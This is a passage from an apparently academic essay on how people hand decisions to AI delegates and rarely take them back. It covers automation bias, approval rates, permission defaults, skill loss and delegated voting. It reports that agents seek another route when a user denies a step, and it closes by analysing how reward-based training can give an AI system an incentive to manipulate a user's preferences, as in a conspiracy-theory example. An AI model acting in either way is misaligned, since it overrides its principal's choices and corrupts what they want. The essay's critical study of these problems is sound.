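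Experts do this too, even when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The system was simulated, so the effect in a hospital may be larger or smaller. Ruth could trust her delegate even more, since it might have been right for ten years, while the radiologists came to trust the system after only ten correct suggestions.

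*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that no remedy reliably removes it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people also defer more when an answer is harder to check. Explanations do not consistently help, and sometimes they increase trust in wrong advice. This makes it less likely that a highly capable delegate could keep its principal in charge by explaining itself, since its proposals would be the hardest to check.

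However, one trial in ordinary medical practice suggests that doctors don't always defer to a chatbot, at least when they can question and examine the patient themselves. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The trial is weaker evidence about how doctors respond to bad advice, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

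Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also note, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. When Ruth is asked for an approval, she always sees the AI's decision first, whereas with a reserved decision she could make up her mind first.

### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are routine and should be approved, so the 97% approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But the difference still needs an explanation, because users reject plans 13 times as often as commands.

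Part of the difference between approving actions and approving plans is what each request contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script, and the request does not show that code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A plan at least states what the agent is trying to do, so users can compare that with what they wanted.

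Refusing a plan also achieves more than refusing one of its steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission for a step. Suppose Ruth does not want to leave her job at the depot, and stops her delegate from emailing her CV to the hospital. The delegate may fill in the hospital's online form instead, so she has to refuse the job search itself to prevent the application.

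However, the 39% may overstate how critical people are. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers and found that they often revised a plan several times before letting the agent start. Rejecting a plan can therefore be an ordinary step in writing it. Anthropic did not test its users with a deliberately bad plan, so nobody knows whether they would catch one more often than they catch a bad command. The figure does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them.

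Experienced users seem to prefer overseeing agents through plans and milestones to watching them work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, but put considerable effort into drafting plans with it. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed wanted their coding agents to check in at key milestones.

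Examining plans also lets Ruth cover more decisions. If her 2,000 decisions belong to 40 plans of 50 decisions each, and a plan takes ten minutes to examine, her hour covers six plans, or 300 decisions, which is 15% of the total instead of 1%. The gain is real only if the plan settles what matters and the delegate keeps to it. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study took a good plan as proof of what the agent then did. In online discussions that Park and colleagues studied, developers complained that agents changed the criteria or added work nobody had asked for. One of their participants said that a plan never captures the participant's full intent, and that the agent's guesses become visible only in the finished work. A developer can then run tests, but Ruth has no equivalent for a conversation her delegate has had with her son's teacher.

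More capable delegates will probably stick to their plans better, but their plans may be harder to judge. A delegate that can predict Ruth's reactions could write plans she almost never rejects. Her rejection rate would fall whether the plans suited her or the delegate had learned how to word them.

Ruth can still judge well whether she wants to leave the depot, even if she cannot judge how the delegate looks for another job. Her own wishes are the main evidence, and on Raz's account she needs to make decisions of this kind to be part author of her life. But she can make this one only if the delegate asks her about it separately. If the job search appears as item 14 in a plan called "more evenings at home", she may approve it along with the rest.

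## Why people hand over more decisions over time

Ruth might approve every payment her delegate makes in the first month. After a year she might ask to see only payments over $200, and after five years only changes to the mortgage. She takes each step because the previous one caused no trouble, without ever deciding that the delegate should run her finances.

### What it costs to step in

Ruth can improve a proposal by reviewing it, or she can spoil it. Suppose the delegate gets a share e of its decisions wrong, judged by her own wishes. She corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the number she prevents per decision, less the number she causes, is

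e × c − (1 − e) × f

Suppose a principal corrects 60% of her delegate's mistakes and overturns 5% of its good proposals. If the delegate is wrong 20% of the time, reviewing 100 proposals prevents 12 mistakes and causes four. If it is wrong 1% of the time, reviewing 100 proposals prevents fewer than one mistake and causes about five. When the delegate's error rate is below about 8%, she would get better results by accepting every proposal without review, even if reviewing took no time.

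Ruth has not become a worse reviewer in this example, but the delegate now gives her fewer mistakes to find and more good proposals to spoil. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper also notes that the outcome depends on the design of the interaction and the reviewer's expertise, so review does not always do harm.

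People also hand over more decisions to save effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save, so Ruth might stop reviewing her delegate's decisions well before her reviews start to make them worse.

The formula includes only the value of results, not the value of Ruth's making a decision herself. Someone who cares only about results has a reason to hand over more each time the delegate improves, but someone who agrees with Mill that deciding for oneself has value has a reason to stop at some point.

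### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain et al., 2026) tested how readily people hand over decisions to an agent that is better than they are. The results cover 243 people, recruited online, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to themselves but not to the others. On each turn one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and players who gained more from trading earned a larger bonus.

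Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different helper. Players chose on every turn whether to use the helper. The advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already worked out. The delegate made the move, and the player could not veto it. All three used the same agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Helper | Players who preferred it | Change in group surplus from the human baseline | Offers made with its help | Responses made with its help |
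|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.006 | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 | 43.4% | 27.3% |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 | 48.5% | 26.4% |

The other 21.4% preferred to play without help. Group surplus is what the group gained from trading, as a share of the most it could have gained. In an earlier experiment with the same pay and recruitment rules, groups without AI had a surplus of 0.537. Only access to the delegate raised this noticeably (p = .03), but the p-value rises to .10 after a correction for three comparisons, so the gain may be due to chance.

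The delegate's gain probably came from the kind of trades it offered. People tend to offer cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one, while the delegate offered larger, lopsided trades that left both sides better off. The advisor was equally able and could recommend the same sort of trade, but it helped less. Players sent its offers unchanged only 70.6% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the players' edits filtered out the best offers.

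The players would not necessarily have done better by handing over every decision. In the delegate games, they made about half of the offers and nearly three-quarters of the responses themselves. Those groups scored about 0.62, compared with 0.595 in simulations where the agent played all three sides. The estimates are too imprecise to show that mixing human and agent decisions was better, but it was not obviously worse.

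Players also did not hand over more decisions as the game went on. Their use of AI for offers held roughly steady, and their use of it for responses fell with all three helpers. Perhaps accepting or declining became easy once they understood the game, while coming up with a good offer stayed hard. That would be a sensible way to divide the work. The pattern counts against the idea that delegation always grows, but nine turns are too few to show what happens over months. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately did not tell players how good the agent was, so some may have held back because they doubted its ability, and would have delegated more with experience.

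*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes similar reluctance in an experiment where agents played a group game for their principals. Most of the principals said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. But the agent in *Choose Your Agent* was only slightly better than its users. With a far more capable delegate, people would lose more with each edit they made to keep control.

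### What programmers do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that among people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops to ask permission. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as their experience increased, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

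Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have gone from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, and so seldom needs to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

But interruptions per turn can rise without people watching more closely, because each turn may contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. If new and long-standing users differed by as much, interruptions would fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133. The comparison is rough because the experts in that study knew the subject of the task well but had not necessarily used the tool for long. Also,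 people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and some of the more cautious users may have left.

Other figures are consistent with people handing over more because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

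Programmers mostly decide what to do and let AI decide how to do it. Across about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimates that users made about 70% of the first kind of decision and 20% of the second. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found a similar pattern in wider use, studying Claude conversations through an Anthropic tool that gave it only aggregated results. Over half of the conversations involved handing over a consequential task, yet people set the direction in nearly three-quarters. By Raz's standard this is encouraging. However, both studies relied on Claude to classify the conversations, and people can give up a decision without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 data analysts worked with an agent that had a randomly assigned leaning. They followed the agent on 86% of analytical decisions, yet more than half felt that the final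 recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Software is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects the move away from approvals to be slower or to take another form. If Ruth's delegate were far more capable than she is, she could still interrupt it, but she would be less able to tell when she should.

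### Permission settings and a new default

People can also hand over approvals in advance. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or had used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

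Each of these rules is a standing instruction. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" in the middle of a job may only want to finish that job, but the instruction also applies to later ones.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting August 14, 2026. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. People who had set their own default kept it. In late October, Anthropic began extending the change to most of its Claude apps on those plans. Its product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive terminal sessions in current versions.

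Anthropic had safety evidence for the change, including the trial in which 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It also reports that auto mode's users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because the keenest programmers adopted it first. The new default adds protection for people who had been skipping every check, because it sets aside their broadest rules and sends the commands those rules covered to the second model.

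Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex under the old default, and used this habit as part of its argument for the new one. New users now start with most approvals already handed over, before they have seen the agent do anything well. A high rate of automatic approval was some evidence before August that users had come to trust the agent, but it is much weaker evidence now.

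Muse and Dots still ask before they buy anything. If their makers found that people approved nearly every purchase, the makers could argue that these assistants should also stop asking. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, which would give it a financial reason to make that argument.

### Rivals who do not wait

Ruth may also hand over decisions because other people have. Suppose she and nine strangers want the same holiday cottage, and the owner's agent accepts the first offer at the asking price. If all ten review the booking that evening before they commit, each has roughly one chance in ten. If one of them lets a delegate book immediately, that person gets the cottage, so the others do the same the next year. Each then has roughly one chance in ten again, but nobody reviews the booking before it is made.

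Ruth may hand over more decisions without trusting her delegate any more than she did. She might prefer that everyone review their bookings, but reviewing her own won't make others do the same. Employers can create the same pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that productivity targets can reward workers for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it. If Ruth's employer ranked depot managers by how fast they finished their rosters, a manager who checked the delegate's rosters would fall behind.

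People who delegate can still fall behind if their delegates are weaker than other people's. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites negotiation experiments in which consumers with weaker models consistently lost money. Ruth would therefore have reason to choose the most capable delegate she could afford, even though its reasoning may be the hardest for her to follow.

People who don't delegate are not always worse off. In the delegate games of *Choose Your Agent*, players who never used the delegate to make an offer scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players in the human-only experiment. Zhu and colleagues attribute about half of the total benefit to gains by these non-users, who received better offers because other people had delegated. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and players chose whether to use the delegate,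 so those who didn't may have been better at the game.

Still, players lost little by holding out there, because they took turns, so nobody gained by answering faster, and a good trade benefited both sides. The cottage, however, goes to whoever is first, and competition will push people to give up review mainly in markets like that. The owner could remove most of the pressure by collecting offers until the evening and choosing among them.

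### Telling the causes apart

It matters why Ruth hands over a decision. If she has watched the delegate handle her bills well for a year and chooses to stop checking them, she is exercising her agency. If she has just stopped paying attention, or a company has changed a setting, she may have handed over the same decisions without choosing to. If she does it to keep up with rivals, she has chosen, but the rivals' choices have made her options worse.

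Trust in a delegate is earned only if it is based on the delegate's record. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) observes that people rely more on an AI system they judge to be accurate, which is rational. It also observes that a few visible errors can reduce their reliance more than the errors justify. People can also trust a system for bad reasons. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

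The four causes predict different responses to a change in Ruth's circumstances.

| Main cause | The delegate begins to make visible mistakes | The company changes the default | Speed stops winning deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | She checks more, especially the tasks it got wrong | She goes back to the setting she thinks the delegate deserves | Little change |
| Habit | She carries on much as before | She tends to go back to the setting she is used to | Little change |
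| Defaults | She carries on much as before | She follows the new default | Little change |
| Rivalry | She worries, but keeps delegating where delay would cost her | She picks whichever setting is fastest | She starts reviewing again |

A small experiment suggests that trust explains much, but not all, of why people hand over more decisions. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) gave 56 students at an Italian technical university seven questions each about short videos. After seeing the AI's answer, students rated their trust in it and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject its help, use it but check, or delegate fully. When a student's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher.

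After adjusting for trust, the odds of delegating also rose by 22% with each successive task, which compounds to more than a threefold increase over the seven tasks. Trust did not show the same trend, so something other than reported trust was making students readier to delegate. Chiatti and colleagues cannot say whether the students were learning the task, getting comfortable or getting tired. The choices were also hypothetical. In 79% of the cases where students reported high trust, they still preferred to check the answer or do without it, so trusting an AI system does not necessarily mean being willing to give up control.

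Anthropic's change of default could be used to measure the effect of defaults on a much larger scale. In August the change applied to individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If manual approval fell sharply on individual and team plans but barely changed on Enterprise plans, the default would be the likely reason, although Enterprise customers differ in other ways and their administrators often choose the settings. Randomly assigning new users to different defaults would give clearer evidence.

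To test for habit, a company could ask users to consent in advance, then secretly insert harmless but obvious mistakes into the work of a delegate with a long good record and measure how soon users start checking again. To test for rivalry, it could compare how the same people treat decisions that go to whoever answers first with how they treat equally important and difficult decisions that don't. Ruth might let her delegate book the cottage unseen yet read every word of a letter to her landlord's lawyer. If so, competition for the cottage would explain her behaviour better than her opinion of the delegate.

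## Why decisions handed over are seldom taken back

Ruth might let her AI delegate book the family's holiday cottage this summer, intending to choose for herself next year. Taking back that kind of decision would mean choosing the family's holidays again, not just overruling the delegate about one cottage. She can do this whenever she likes, but she might not, even if the delegate gets worse.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Ruth manages her own savings as long as

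own quality + value of deciding − effort > delegate's quality

Quality is a score out of 100 for how well the decisions turn out by the principal's own standards. She values deciding for herself at 10 points, and the effort of deciding subtracts 3 points.

| Stage | Ruth's quality | Ruth's total | Delegate's quality | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 + 10 − 3 = 87 | 85 | Ruth |
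| The delegate improves | 80 | 87 | 92 | The delegate |
| Ruth's unused skill fades | 65 | 65 + 10 − 3 = 72 | 92 | The delegate |
| The delegate slips back | 65 | 72 | 85 | The delegate |

The delegate is equally good at the start and at the end, but Ruth decides only at the start. If she had kept her skill, she would have taken the decision back when the delegate slipped to 85. Now she would take it back only if the delegate fell below 72. Between 72 and 87, whoever was already deciding keeps deciding.

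Ruth could relearn the skill by putting up with worse decisions for a while. If she regained one point of quality with each decision, she would lose 91 points in total over the first 13, compared with leaving them to the delegate. After that she would gain at most two points a time, so she would make up the loss at the 60th decision. That would take a little over a year for a weekly food shop, but several lifetimes for mortgages.

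### Skills that fade and skills that last

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths. Doctors still did some examinations without the software, because the date of the examination determined whether they used it (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). Among 19 experienced doctors, the share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

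A change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the fall. Even if the software caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Shazia Siddique comments in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that vigilance can slip once the AI is off. A doctor who has become less vigilant might recover by concentrating, but one who can no longer recognise an adenoma would need retraining.

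A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Their results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. But the software had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

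Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The evidence is weak because the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Experiments outside medicine point more clearly towards loss. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but once it was taken away they did worse and were more likely to give up. Persistence matters here because anyone who takes a decision back has to keep going through early mistakes.

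How people use the help also matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was removed, particularly if they had done less of the reasoning themselves. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam, while students whose AI tutor gave only hints showed no decline. Ruth's delegate is more like the unrestricted version, because it is meant to spare her the work.

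They also cite research on airline pilots who, after years of automated flying, could still handle the controls well but had become worse at keeping track of the flight. Ruth might likewise remember how to move money between funds long after losing her sense of when to do it.

Most of these studies cover narrow tasks over hours or months, so they provide little evidence about the effects of using a delegate for ten years. If the delegate were far more capable, with a quality of 99, Ruth would not take the decision back even with her skill intact, because her total would still be only 87. The lost skill would matter if the delegate broke down, or if she stopped trusting the company behind it and wanted to manage without a delegate.

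### How partial reliance can become complete

Several formal models published in 2026 describe how reliance and loss of skill can reinforce each other. The clearest, in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), tracks a person's skill θ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share p of tasks the person delegates. The AI's skill θₐ is fixed.

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

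dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, practice on the tasks the person keeps raises their skill, and disuse lowers it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, people delegate more when their own poor performance causes greater losses than the AI's and less when it causes smaller ones, and κ sets how fast they adjust. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

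If a person always delegates 20% of tasks and Δ is 2, their skill settles at two-thirds. But if they adjust that share according to results, they almost always end up either doing everything themselves with full skill or delegating everything with none. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and two people also start at 0.5, the tipping point is delegating one-third of tasks. The person who starts by delegating 30% ends up delegating nothing, and the one who starts at 40% ends up delegating everything. As the second person's skill fades, the AI's advantage grows, which gives that person a reason to delegate more.

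Better AI makes people more likely to end up delegating everything. If the AI's skill is 0.9, even an equally skilled person who starts by delegating more than about 5% of tasks will end up delegating all of them.

Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a qualitative picture and have not fitted it to data on real people. It assumes that people care only about results, and that anyone who keeps practising will eventually perform perfectly and overtake the AI. Their conclusion that people who delegate may do worse in the long run than people without AI depends on the second assumption. Ruth could never overtake a delegate that outthinks everyone, so delegating might not worsen her results, but she would still lose the skill.

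Other models also have tipping points. In the model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), heavy enough use of AI eventually reduces everyone's ability to zero, whatever their starting level. Park, Kim and Han include social pressure to delegate in their model, and calculate that making people do 20% of tasks without AI would preserve 92% more of their capability. That figure deserves little weight. They set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to match a single observed decline, so the match doesn't test the model. Their larger test, on school mathematics scores in 15 countries, uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation.

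### What only the delegate knows

A person could keep all their skills and still be unable to step in, because they no longer know what has been going on. Suppose Ruth's delegate has dealt with her housing cooperative for six years. It has promised one neighbour support over the roof repairs and learned why another opposes every proposal about parking. If Ruth went to the next meeting herself, she could break that promise without knowing about it.

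*Cognitive Debt* (2026) distinguishes a person's unaided ability from a backlog of work done with AI that the person could not reproduce, check or correct alone. Ruth's backlog would include six years of bargains with her neighbours. If catching up raised the effort of deciding from 3 points to 20, her total would be 80 + 10 − 20 = 70, lower than when she had lost her skill.

The experiments on skill reveal little about lost context, because they give people a new puzzle or a new patient with the relevant information in front of them. Context should be easier to recover than skill, since the delegate can keep a record. It could probably brief Ruth better than a departing accountant. But it would also have made far more agreements than an accountant, and she would depend on it to choose which ones to tell her about.

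### Votes that stay where people put them

People also tend to keep an arrangement even when it would be easy to change. Jung mentions that about two million Americans were still paying AOL for dial-up internet in 2015, though some may have had no better connection available.

Delegated voting gives more direct evidence, because the software records each change. In liquid democracy, members can vote themselves or pass their vote to someone else, and can revoke the delegation at any time. The cryptocurrency network Cardano similarly lets holders of its currency assign their votes to representatives. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) found that 94.3% of 220,784 delegators never changed their representative between September 2024 and August 2025, even though switching cost no more than the standard network fee.

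Many of these people may have been satisfied, and some had delegated only recently. The figure also counts changes from one representative to another, so it does not show how many people went back to voting for themselves. A single vote also seldom matters much, so a delegator has less reason to reconsider than Ruth has with her pension.

Germany's Pirate Party used delegated voting to work out its policies. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) examined 14,964 delegations on the party's platform between 2010 and 2013. Before delegating, members had agreed with their chosen delegate on 61% of votes, compared with 51% for two members picked at random, so many had chosen someone who often voted differently from them. Delegations still became more concentrated over time. When a dispute broke out over the power of the most popular delegates, many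 users stopped taking part. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) notes that active logins fell to about 10% of users, and infers that most delegated votes came from old delegation settings. Members may have had little reason to take their votes back, since about 85% of results would have been the same without any delegation.

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network, now requires voters to vote, choose a delegate to follow or confirm their existing choice every six months to keep their full voting power. In the forum discussion *Periodic confirmation of following is released!*, participants calculated that inactive voters had soon lost 66 million units of voting power. After an earlier reset of delegations on one subject, participation was only about 40% and took some time to reach roughly 60%. Much of the delegated power had evidently belonged to people who were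 no longer paying attention. Making delegates' mandates expire could therefore leave many decisions with nobody to make them.

But some voters did take their votes back. According to one participant, holders of about 30 million units stopped following the DFINITY Foundation, which helps develop the network, and began casting their own votes. The foundation's share of the vote on one type of proposal fell from 94.8% to 87.8%. Voting power depends on holdings, so a few large holders could account for most of the change.

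### Institutions that expect a delegate

Organisations can also adapt to delegation so much that members find it hard to take part without it. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) describes two online organisations, ENS and Gitcoin, that asked people to name a delegate when they claimed their voting tokens. On average, about 60% of ENS token holders took part in a vote or had a delegate who did. The requirement gave more people some representation, but it also meant new members delegated before they had ever voted.

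Ruth's clinic might close its telephone line once most patients booked through delegates. The cooperative might send out 400 pages the night before a meeting, because delegates can read them in seconds. Ruth would still have the right to book her own appointments and vote for herself. But if reading the papers raised the effort of deciding to 30 points, her total would drop to 60 even if she had kept her skill.

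She might also find fewer people to learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI. In the paper's model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. Good personal advice from AI makes this effort less worthwhile, so shared knowledge shrinks and can eventually disappear.

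*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know to the young. A depot's older drivers might preserve some knowledge this way, at least until they retire. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that some general knowledge survives if AI can produce new knowledge itself, and Ruth could still learn from that, though probably by asking another AI.

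### When people do take decisions back

People seem more willing to take decisions back when they can compare the delegate's results with recent results of their own. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) found in a trading experiment that whether people used an algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done alone and how well it had done for them. The chip traders also came to use AI less for judging offers. Experienced programmers interrupt their agents more, though stopping an agent on one job doesn't mean they go back to doing that kind of work themselves.

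After five years, Ruth would have no recent results of her own. She could see how her savings had grown, but not how they would have grown if she had managed them. She is therefore more likely to take back decisions about the family's meals, which she can judge every evening, than decisions about her pension.

People can also accept a lot of help without handing over the decision. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* examines an automated adviser for employee savings plans. The adviser proposed investments and alerted savers when their portfolios drifted too far from their targets, but savers were free to ignore it. Those with the service paid more attention to their investments, traded more, and used the alerts to stay closer to their targets. The study covered 38,000 French investors over five years, according to *Do robots make us better investors?*, TSE's interview with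 one of the researchers. Savers who signed up may already have been taking more interest in their money, but the result still counts against the idea that automated advice always makes people disengage.

*As Time Goes By* (2023) suggests that people may revoke a delegated vote because they dislike what the delegate has done since, doubt its integrity or have come to understand the issue better. Ruth could have any of these reasons, but each would become less likely over the years. A delegate that predicts her wishes well will seldom do anything she dislikes, and a dishonest one that outthinks her could hide its dishonesty. She is also unlikely to learn more about pensions once she has stopped reading about them.

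Even if Ruth lost faith in her delegate, she might not take back any decisions. If Muse mishandled her savings, she could switch to a Dot the same afternoon. The new delegate might serve her better, but she still would not be managing her savings herself.

### Whether the lost skill matters

One reply is that losing a skill does no harm as long as people can still judge what they value. Many drivers have forgotten how to read a paper map, but they still decide where to go. Ruth could likewise forget how to compare pension funds and still know what kind of retirement she wants. The delegate would supply the skill, much as Valdman's experts would.

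Acemoglu and colleagues write that people who learn about investment come to recognise their own needs and form their preferences as they learn, which counts against this reply. They assume this rather than prove it, but it is plausible. Ruth might say that she wants a safe pension until she learns that the safest fund could leave her short of money at 85. Only then does she have to consider whether a bad year for her investments now would trouble her more than having too little money in old age.

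The delegate could explain that choice to her in ten minutes, so she would not have to relearn how to pick funds. The reply therefore works for many technical skills. It is weaker when people find out what they want by working through the options, as Ruth might if she had to decide whether her elderly mother should move in with her. She could visit care homes, talk to her mother and son, and discover that she minds the loss of privacy less than she expected.

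Even with a clear idea of the retirement she wanted, she would need some knowledge of pensions to notice if the delegate began choosing funds that paid a commission to the company behind it.

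## Why a delegate may be rewarded for changing what its principal wants

A delegate that earns no commission could still be rewarded for changing what Ruth wants. Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score an agent's conduct and adjust the agent to make high-scoring conduct more likely. Suppose they score Ruth's delegate by how satisfied she is. It can raise the score by getting her what she wants, or by leading her to want something that is easier to get. Preference influence is any effect of the delegate's conduct on what she wants or values. Much of this influence is harmless or welcome, but it is hard to design a score that rewards only the welcome kind.

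Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function R that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process is

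⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Θ is the set of states of mind they could reach, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T now gives the chance that an action will lead from situation s and state of mind θ to a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′. An action can therefore change both Ruth's circumstances and how she judges them.

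Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of how that person's θ develops, compared with the system doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best-scoring way of acting has this effect, whether or not the system intends it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. The score Bob gives each action depends on his outlook at the time.

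| Bob's outlook | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the developers add up the scores Bob gives at each moment, over a horizon of H steps. If the system always leaves him alone, the total is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he hates the first step and enjoys all the others, so the total is

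−100 + 100(H − 1)

Over two steps, leaving him alone yields a reward of 20, while converting him yields 0. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, and the gap grows as the horizon lengthens. For any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-reward plan is to convert him at once and keep him converted.

A stronger objection from Bob would only postpone this. If the system acted once a day for ten years, he would have to score his conversion below −328,400 to make leaving him alone the better plan. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the original Bob could exaggerate his scores to protect his outlook, the converted Bob could do the same, and each would keep exaggerating further to outweigh the other.
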